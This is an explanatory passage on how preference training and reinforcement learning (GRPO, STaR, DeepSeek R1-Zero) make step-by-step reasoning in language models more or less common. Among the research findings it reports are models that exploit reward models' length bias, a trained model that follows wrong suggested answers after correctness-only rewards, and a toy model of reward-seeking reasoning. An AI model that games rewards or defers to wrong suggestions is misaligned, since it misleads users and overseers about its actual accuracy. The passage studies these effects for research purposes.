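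They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the normal reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased toward longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of comparisons.

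In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave in 2023 to 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may sometimes be right, since a fuller answer is often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length.

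Correctness matters to raters too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which annotators explained their choices in writing, 49% of the explanations contained words about correctness and 31% contained words about the response's length.

#### Do they like the steps themselves?

None of Chen and colleagues' twelve features measures whether a response shows its reasoning, and researchers have rarely tried to separate a preference for visible steps from a preference for length or correct answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes tests on pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. Reward models' preferences matched people's most closely on structure, with a mismatch of about 15%, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Worked solutions often have a clear structure, so this shared preference may favor them, but it may also favor structured responses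 that involve no reasoning, such as a list of holiday tips.

The closest test uses models as judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models whether an answer was correct, showing them the same answer with and without the reasoning that had led to it. On one set of factual questions, 23% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 58% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted fewer with the reasoning, 19% instead of 43%, because the reasoning exposed errors. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers.

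Raters seem to favor visible reasoning partly because it is fluent. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% when Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. It fell only to 86% when they put the same facts at the end.

These results show that visible steps can persuade a weak judge even when the answer is wrong, but not that people prefer to read steps. The judges decided whether answers were correct, not which response they liked more, and showing the reasoning also made the text longer. A cleaner test would ask people to choose between two responses with the same answer and the same length, one that works towards the answer and one that states it immediately and then elaborates.

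#### What happens when developers penalise length

Developers often subtract a length penalty from the reward, and the need for one can grow with repeated training. *AIPO* (2024) reports that several rounds of preference training, each using new responses from the latest model, improved results but worsened the model's tendency to write overly long responses.

A penalty meant to shorten responses can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Neither change appeared without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases like the preference for long responses. None reported enough evidence to show that the bias had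 been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

The study did not count reasoning steps, but its weaker length penalty took away 4 points of reward per 100 tokens, so a response with 100 tokens of working would have to earn 4 points more than a direct answer to break even. A penalty meant to cut padding could therefore push a model back towards direct answers, at least on questions where the steps add little to the score.

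### Training the reasoning through its results

Preference training can also improve the steps themselves if the pairs differ in the quality of reasoning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. Pang and colleagues paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, trained the model on about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and repeated the process with the new model.

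Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions reached 63.5%, fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions reached 65.2%, and ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%. The method that produced the larger gains added a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred solution, divided by the solution's length, to the DPO loss.

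Changes in probability during training help explain the difference. Ordinary DPO made the correct solutions less probable, which is the weakness in its loss. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone made both correct and incorrect solutions more probable, presumably because they look much the same. The combined loss made the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

Every prompt in this experiment asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the pairs usually compared two worked solutions and did little to train the model to prefer steps over a direct answer. The gain came mostly from what follows the opening, the second of the two factors in a response's probability. Voting over 32 samples from the original model gave a smaller gain, with the most common answer right only 70.7% of the time.

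#### Hidden thinking for ordinary requests

A program can check a GSM8K answer but not a poem or a meal plan. In *Thinking LLMs*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write private thoughts before replying to all kinds of requests. The model produced eight outputs per prompt, and a judge model scored them by seeing only the replies, so a preference for visible reasoning could not affect the scores. The researchers then paired the best and worst outputs, including their thoughts, for DPO, which made thoughts more likely only when a good reply followed them.

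At first, thinking made the replies worse. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the untrained model won 24.9% of comparisons when replying normally and 17.3% when told to think first. After training, the thinking model won 52.5%. A version trained the same way without private thoughts won 48.4%, so most of the improvement came from preference training in general, and thinking added about four points. The thoughts shrank by 30% to 61% over four rounds of training, depending on the prompt used to start them. Wu and colleagues also had to penalise long replies to stop the replies from growing.

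In their experiments on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote out its steps by default, without being asked, and scored 79.2%. When told to output only the number, it scored 69.7%, though it often still included some arithmetic. Meta had already used both instruction tuning and preference training on this model, so we can't tell from this result which of them made steps the default for maths. After further preference training on general requests, only 2.2% of which involved maths, the answer-only score of the model without private thoughts fell to 51.3%, and the thinking models scored even lower.

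Bhaskar and colleagues used a stronger version of the same idea. Their models wrote long reasoning and then a reply, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored only the reply. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests. For each thinking model, they trained a matching model that replied without thinking first, using the same prompts, reward model and algorithm. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks after training with GRPO, a reinforcement algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

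| Starting model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned first | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned first | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned first | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned first | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Thinking helped in every case, but reinforcement wasn't always the reason. The fine-tuning before reinforcement used replies from a Gemini model, which included a reasoning passage only for the thinking versions. After fine-tuning alone, the thinking version of Qwen2.5-7B led by 6.8 points, and reinforcement narrowed its lead to 3.7. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead grew from 0.9 points to 8.2. Among the models fine-tuned first, reinforcement widened the lead only for the two Instruct models. The two models with no fine-tuning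 scored slightly lower with thinking than without it before reinforcement, so their whole lead came from reinforcement.

The fine-tuning also taught the models to think before every reply, and a fixed prompt got models without fine-tuning to use the same format. So these scores measure how much thinking helps, not whether preference training would make a model start thinking on its own.

Most of the scores come from model judges. In a blind human comparison on 50 requests, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the non-thinking version 62% of the time, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The benefit did not extend to maths. On MATH500, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% and the non-thinking version 50.6%. Long reasoning learned from maths also carried over poorly to chat and creative writing. A Llama model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1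 averaged 19.9 on these tasks, compared with 46.8 for the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The reward model's other biases still shaped the replies when the reasoning was hidden from it. During reinforcement, replies grew by 170 words in the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 166 in the version without thinking. The version without thinking added about seven bullet points per reply, compared with three for the thinking version. The thinking version more often praised its own reply or ended with an offer to continue the conversation.

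## How repeated reinforcement turns a rare kind of answer into the usual one

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses, so each update changes the responses used in the next one. If one update makes written steps slightly more common, the next batch of responses contains more of them to reinforce. Over many rounds, a kind of response the model rarely gave can become its default.

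### The policy gradient

Suppose each response y to a prompt x earns a reward r(y), such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible response. Training should move the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient of J, written ∇J. Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are far too many responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

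∇J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log p(y | x)

This average over the model's own policy is called the policy gradient. Developers can estimate it by sampling responses from the model, computing r(y) × ∇log p(y | x) for each one and taking the mean.

The term ∇log p(y | x) is the same update direction that supervised fine-tuning would use if y were a training example. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the process as guess-and-check, in which the model generates guesses and is then trained on each one as an example weighted by its reward.

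Most methods first subtract a baseline from every reward, and the result is called the response's advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1 and an equal push on every response cancels out, but it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Responses that score below the baseline have a negative advantage, so training makes them less probable.

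GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical step, with eight responses per prompt. If two of the eight are right, each right response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are right, the advantages become 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights.

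Every token in a response normally gets the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces the response's opening word, its layout, its written steps and even any mistakes that didn't affect the answer. This is how a program that checks only the final answer can make explicit reasoning more common.

### A model with two strategies

The following model is a made-up illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out almost everything about a real network. It has one adjustable number, θ. With probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) the model writes steps, and it is then right at a rate a. Otherwise it answers directly and is right at a rate b. The average reward is

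J = pa + (1 − p)b

The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Suppose that training changes θ continuously, at a speed equal to this gradient. Let O be the starting odds against steps, (1 − p₀)/p₀. The time until half of all responses contain steps is then

t = [O − 1/O + 2 ln O] / (a − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the share takes about 62 units of time to rise from 5% to 50%, and another 62 to reach 95%. Rising from 0.5% to 50% takes about 524 units, and nearly half of that time passes before the share reaches 1%. The units don't correspond to any particular number of training steps, so only the ratios between these times are meaningful.

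A rare habit spreads slowly at first because it seldom appears during training. The push on θ is about 0.002 when 0.5% of answers show the habit, compared with 0.1 when 50% do. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar slow start and sudden rise when they rewarded the word "absolutely".

Real runs may get through the slow phase faster because developers mostly use optimisers such as AdamW, which scale up small gradients. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also roughly double the speed here.

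The formula describes the average change, but an actual run depends on which responses the model samples. When 0.5% of responses contain steps, about 96% of groups of eight contain none, so those groups can't be used to compare reasoning with answering directly. If the share were one in a million, a run of 100,000 samples would have a 90% chance of never producing a response with steps, in which case reinforcement would have none to reward, however useful the steps would be.

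If the model is equally accurate with and without steps (a = b), as on a question it always gets right, the gradient is zero and reinforcement favours neither. If steps make the model less accurate, as Kojima and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA, reinforcement favours direct answers. So if a language model starts reasoning at length about easy questions after reinforcement, then under this mathematical model the habit must have generalised from harder ones.

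### When worked examples are rare

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a similar change in small transformers. They trained the models from scratch, which let them control how often the models saw worked examples. The task was to find the product, or parity, of a string of numbers, each 1 or −1. The response gave the running product after each number in a share p of the examples, and only the final answer in the rest.

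When a model writes out running products, each step is a single multiplication, which it learns easily. Theorists believe that learning to predict the whole product at once takes exponentially many examples. A small transformer is deep enough to compute the whole product, so the difficulty is in learning to do so. Written steps also help with a separate problem, the limits on a transformer's serial computation.

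In one experiment, the strings had 50 numbers and a quarter of the training examples showed running products. The models learned to copy this mix, writing out the products in about a quarter of their sampled responses and guessing in the rest. The responses with products were correct and the guesses were correct half the time, so overall accuracy under sampling settled at 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Greedy decoding always gave a short guess, so it did no better than chance even after roughly ten million examples.

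Greedy decoding starts to produce worked responses only when p, the probability of sampling one, passes 1/3. A worked response always opens with the first input number, and half of the short guesses match that number, so it is the most probable first token at any p. After that token, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so continuing is more probable only when p is above 1/3. The transformers switched to worked responses at about the same point.

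Reinforcement got the models past this threshold quickly. One of the methods, STaR, has the model sample responses, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on what is left. All of the worked responses survive, but only half of the guesses do, so the odds of a worked response double:

p_next = 2p/(1 + p)

A model that starts at 25% reaches 40% after one round, which is enough. Starting from 1% would take six rounds, and starting from 0.1% would take nine. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simplified linear model, where the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. In their experiments with transformers, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and responses grew from one number to 50.

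In the invented two-strategy model, making steps ten times rarer made the wait more than eight times longer. If that model went through STaR instead, its odds would also double each round, because a/b = 2, and it would pass 50% in five rounds from 5% or eight from 0.5%. Rarity adds so few rounds because each one fits the model fully to the filtered responses, however few of them contain steps, whereas a gradient step moves θ only in proportion to how often steps appear. Rare steps do require more sampling under STaR, since at 0.5% a thousand samples contain only about five responses with steps.

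The speed also depended on what the models had learned beforehand. When Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement too early in pretraining, responses could grow longer without the model learning to solve the task. They found a similar limit in multiplication, where the worked examples showed the grade-school method. With five-digit numbers and worked examples in a quarter of the data, reinforcement raised greedy accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and worked examples in only 10% of the data, none of three models learned the grade-school method in pretraining, and reinforcement failed too.

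Tsilivis and colleagues also tried this with Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K solutions but kept the working in only about 5% of them. The model mostly gave short responses at first, but GRPO soon made long ones the norm, and its accuracy caught up with that of a model trained on full working throughout. This directly demonstrates that reinforcement can change a default in a real language model, though the researchers had created the short-answer default themselves. The model then went on improving, and its responses stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining by then.

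### Several ways to reason

Models usually have more than two ways to respond. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) sorted responses into reasoning patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end. They compared models before and after reinforcement on long sums, difficult maths problems and a number game in which the player adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target.

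Chen and colleagues measured how well each pattern worked, apart from how often the model chose it, by prefilling the start of a response that used it. After reinforcement, the models chose the more successful patterns more often. In the number game, the model switched from a poor pattern to the best one, while the success rate of each pattern barely changed. In some other cases the success rates did change, so reinforcement didn't always work only by changing which patterns the models chose. A language model also did much of the sorting, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its categories need further checking.

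Chen and colleagues assume in their theory that each pattern has a fixed success rate and that training changes only how often the model chooses each one. When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the optimum has the same form as in preference training, with each pattern's success rate as its reward. They then drop the penalty and ask how long training takes to settle on the best pattern.

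Training is fast if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, because only the best pattern then has a positive advantage. With just two patterns this condition always holds, since the overall accuracy is an average of their success rates and lies between them.

Adding a worse option can change this. In one of their examples, the best pattern starts at 5%, the runner-up at 70% and the worst at 25%. Suppose, with invented success rates, that these are explicit reasoning (right 90% of the time), direct answers (70%) and rambling responses (10%). Overall accuracy is 56%, so direct answers are also better than average. A pattern's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average, which is 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017 for explicit reasoning and 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.098 for direct answers. Because the probabilities computed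 from these scores must sum to 1, the faster rise for direct answers at first makes explicit reasoning rarer, even though it is the most accurate option.

Chen and colleagues call this period the entanglement stage. It ends once overall accuracy rises above the second-best pattern's success rate, but their bound on how long that takes can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern gets rarer. Someone who stopped a run during this stage might conclude that reinforcement favours direct answers.

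Supervised fine-tuning can make the best pattern common enough for reinforcement to strengthen it quickly. Chen and colleagues tested this on long sums by fine-tuning models on different mixes of data before reinforcement. Some models converged rapidly on the best pattern and others made slow progress at first, as the theory predicts.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model's choice of strategy would change faster than its skill at using each one. If responses that use the same strategy earn nearly the same reward, but rewards differ more between strategies, training has a stronger signal for choosing between strategies than for improving how the model uses them.

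#### When two strategies are equally good

The starting mix of strategies can matter even when two of them earn the same reward. The research group Geodesic showed this in a 2026 toy model with three possible actions, two of which earned the same reward while the third earned less. Whichever of the two equally rewarded actions was more common at the start increased its lead over the other.

This again happens because the push on each kind of answer is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly and directly 30% of the time, correctly with steps 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Both kinds of correct answer have an advantage of 0.6, but the push on direct answers is three times as large. In continuous time, the ratio of direct answers to correct answers with steps keeps growing as long as some wrong answers remain.

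This complicates the lesson from a = b. On easy questions, reward may not be neutral in practice, because making correct answers more common can exaggerate the model's existing habits. A model that usually answers easy questions directly could come to do so even more often.

Chance also affects which action becomes the usual one. When Geodesic started the two good actions at equal probabilities and updated from small samples, different runs ended up favouring different actions. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced this variation. In another version, one action received a reward of 0.8 and another 1.0. If the better action started out rare enough, the model learned the 0.8 action first and switched only after much more training. Geodesic stress that toy models like these don't prove that language models behave the same way.

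### How a habit reaches questions that don't reward it

The expression p(1 − p)(a − b) is also the covariance between writing steps and answering correctly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a general version in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. For any trait that a reader could score from the text of a response, the change in the trait's average level after an update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. Evolutionary biologists use the same result, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population.

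A trait that the reward function doesn't measure can therefore spread if it tends to occur in the responses that training reinforces, even if it isn't what made them good. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When at least half of the training suggestions were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

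Written steps could become more common in the same way, because they tend to appear with correct answers, whether or not the model relied on them. An increase in explicit reasoning after reinforcement is therefore weak evidence that the steps help the model reach those answers.

The Price equation gives the change on whichever questions one measures, but it doesn't predict how reinforcing steps on hard questions will affect responses to easy ones. The two-strategy model can give a rough idea if easy questions have their own θ. Suppose this θ moves half as far as the one for hard questions, because the same weights affect both. If the share of responses with steps rises from 5% to 95% on hard questions, it rises from 5% to 50% on easy ones, even though steps brought no higher reward there. The factor of one half is invented and would have to be measured in a real model.

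*Physics of RL* (2026) builds a larger toy model around this kind of transfer. It focuses on reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn it reward, but according to the post, much of the argument applies to other patterns of thought. Unlike the two-strategy model, this toy model lets success rates improve with practice. A pattern can become the usual one because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. But a rare pattern gets little practice, so a model that usually answers directly will mostly get better at answering directly.

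Training on many kinds of task can offset this disadvantage. In the toy model, each task where a general pattern helps also makes it a little more common on other tasks. In simulations, more varied tasks favoured the general pattern, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as task-specific skills. Explicit reasoning could plausibly meet both conditions, because the same habit of working through a problem helps with algebra and with programming. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every response either shows the pattern or doesn't.

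Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that experiments on several models and reinforcement setups support the framework.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

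So far, reinforcement has mostly replaced one habit with another. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a model instead learned to use different strategies for different problems.

The problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, in which every result is the remainder after division by 11. Scrambled symbols stood for the numbers, so the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it had already learned. Evaluation problems asked for the result of a series of operations. For example, starting from 7, adding 2 and then multiplying by 4 gives 36, which leaves a remainder of 3. Inversion problems gave the operations and the result, and asked for the starting number.

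Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote worked solutions of two kinds. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation problems but, for inversion problems, requires carrying an unknown x through every step and solving an equation at the end. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which is easy for inversion problems but awkward for evaluation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five operations. They trained one version on only forward solutions, another on only backward ones, and a third on an even mix.

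All three models scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The forward model solved nearly every evaluation problem but only 60% to 65% of inversion problems. The backward model solved nearly every inversion problem but only 55% to 60% of evaluation problems. The mixed model picked a strategy at random, so about half the time it used the one less suited to the problem.

The researchers then trained each model with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The main experiment used harder problems with six to nine operations, and a comparison used problems with two to five. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct on the harder problems.

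| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement on 2–5 operations | After reinforcement on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

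After training on the harder problems, the mixed model scored 95.7% overall. The forward model levelled off near 60% and the backward model near 50%, because neither improved on the problems that didn't suit its strategy. The three models had looked equally capable on the shorter problems, so their scores there didn't predict how much reinforcement would help.

The mixed model had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. It could not have reached its score with only one of these strategies, because each fails on about half of the problems even when the model has learned it well.

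Response counts alone can make routing look like one habit taking over. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the training with 75% and then 90% evaluation problems, and each time the share of forward reasoning rose to match. Even at 90%, the model still used backward reasoning on the inversion problems, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. In terms of the two-strategy model, p now had a different value for each type of problem.

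The same could be true of explicit reasoning. If 90% of a model's responses to a test contain reasoning steps, the model may use steps by default, or it may have learned that 90% of the questions need them. Only a breakdown by type of question can show which explanation is right.

Reinforcement doesn't always produce routing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which models that had seen several output formats settled on one, which wasn't always the best. In their own checks, when Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the mixed model's final reward was only 51% to 54% in three of four settings, about what a single strategy earns. The large updates may have let one strategy take over before the model learned to tell the problems apart, but the researchers don't report which strategies these models used.

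#### Getting better at a strategy

The backward model had only one strategy, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems must have come from getting better at using that strategy, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy improvement. This appeared only when reinforcement used problems harder than those in the fine-tuning data. Training on more problems with two to five operations made both single-strategy models slightly worse on longer problems. The mixed model still improved with the easier problems, from 47.0% to 60.0% overall, because it could learn which strategy to use.

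Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider selection the main cause of the mixed model's success. Selection took about 40 training steps to learn, while accuracy within each type of problem kept rising long afterwards. How much of the gain to credit to selection depends on how one counts, because most of it required both selection and improved skill. Getting better at a strategy helps little if the model uses it on the wrong problems. Judging by the single-strategy models, perfect selection with no improvement in skill would have raised the mixed model from 47% to about 68%, while improved skill with no selection would have raised it only to about 54%.

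A further experiment tested whether reinforcement could teach a model to combine skills. Each problem chained three to five evaluation or inversion parts, with each answer feeding into the next. Reinforcement extended the skill to these longer chains only when the fine-tuning data included some chains of two parts. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues, whose models did learn through reinforcement to combine skills they already had.

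## What changes during full-scale reinforcement on problems with checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had trained by reinforcement alone from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected human-written solutions would limit the methods the model tried. Much of the argument about what reinforcement adds to a model began with this run.

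### The R1-Zero run

Every training prompt used the same template. It described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through the problem and then gives the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and proper use of the tags, and did not score the reasoning itself. A program checked the result against a reference answer or, for code, a set of tests.

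At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared responses to the same question with one another. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the average response to a training question grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, the model soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

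R1-Zero's training template asked for reasoning and the reward gave credit for the tags around it, so the model was never free to answer directly, though people often describe it as having learned to reason unprompted. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same template and 500 MATH questions to the base model and to R1-Zero. The base model's correct responses averaged 621 characters, and R1-Zero's averaged 4,965. The base model already showed its working, so reinforcement changed the length and style of that working.

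Part of the growth in response length depended on the token limit. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200, then doubled the cap, and both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. But correct responses became about eight times longer in Liu and colleagues' sample, so the words may have made up no more of the text than before. This comparison is rough because the two counts used different questions. The word "wait" is better evidence of a change in style. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000, though this last increase came around the time the length cap was doubled.

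### What the later stages of R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores after each stage, including IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IF-Eval |
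|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 | 46.6 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of rewritten traces | 59.0 | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| 2. Reinforcement on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 | 72.0 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| 4. Reinforcement with checkable and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek took the stage 1 traces from R1-Zero, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, whereas R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* states that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices, so reinforcement is not the main source of the voice in R1's reasoning.

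Stage 3 taught the model when to reason. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces, and the other 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar requests. DeepSeek added a reasoning passage to some of those but not to simple messages such as "hello". The finished model spends fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems. Reinforcement may have increased that difference, but supervised examples taught the model to reply directly to greetings, at least.

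DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final reply, not the reasoning, and DeepSeek had trained it on pairs of replies of similar length to limit the usual bias toward long answers. Stage 4 greatly improved the chat score but barely changed the maths score. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only briefly because, with more steps, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

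### Did reflection emerge during training?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from partway through the R1-Zero run in which the model breaks off an algebra solution, writes "wait" three times and then "aha moment", and starts again. The paper presents checking and backtracking as behaviours that emerged from reinforcement.

Liu and colleagues found the same behaviours in the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in its solutions. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected at times. They counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also classified it as reflective, because either test alone made mistakes. For example, the phrase "check again" can just mean trying the next number. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement made an existing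 behaviour more common.

The base model could have picked up the habit from its training text. DeepSeek says it used only web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement would work without such exposure by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement can work on a base model that hasn't seen another reasoning model's traces, though the base model may still have seen plenty of checking and correcting in ordinary mathematical writing.

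More reflection doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is hard to interpret, because a model may reflect mainly when a solution has already gone wrong, and without reflection those solutions might have been wrong even more often. They also leave open the possibility that reflection helps during training by giving the model more approaches to try.

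### A term that lengthens wrong answers

Researchers often took growing responses as a sign of growing ability. Liu and colleagues found a more mundane cause in the formula for GRPO. Leaving out some details, the update for a group of G responses is

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/L_i) × Σ_t A_i × ∇log p(token t of response i)

where A_i is the advantage of response i and L_i is its length in tokens. Dividing by L_i spreads a fixed amount of push over the whole response, so each token in a long response gets less of it.

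In the earlier group, two of eight responses are right, so right responses have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Suppose some responses have 200 tokens and others 2,000. The corrected version in the last column divides by a constant, here 3,000, whatever the length.

| Response | Push per token, GRPO (× 1,000) | Push per token, corrected (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 8.7 | 0.25 |
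| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −2.9 | −0.083 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.29 | −0.083 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, since changing the learning rate can rescale a whole column. Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Training therefore reduces short wrong responses faster than long ones, and the wrong responses that remain get longer. Among right responses, the bias favours short ones. On hard questions, where most responses are wrong, the pressure toward longer responses can outweigh the pressure toward shorter ones.

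The corrected version, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It multiplies the advantage by about 3 when one response in eight is right and by 2 when four are. Without it, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, or 0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

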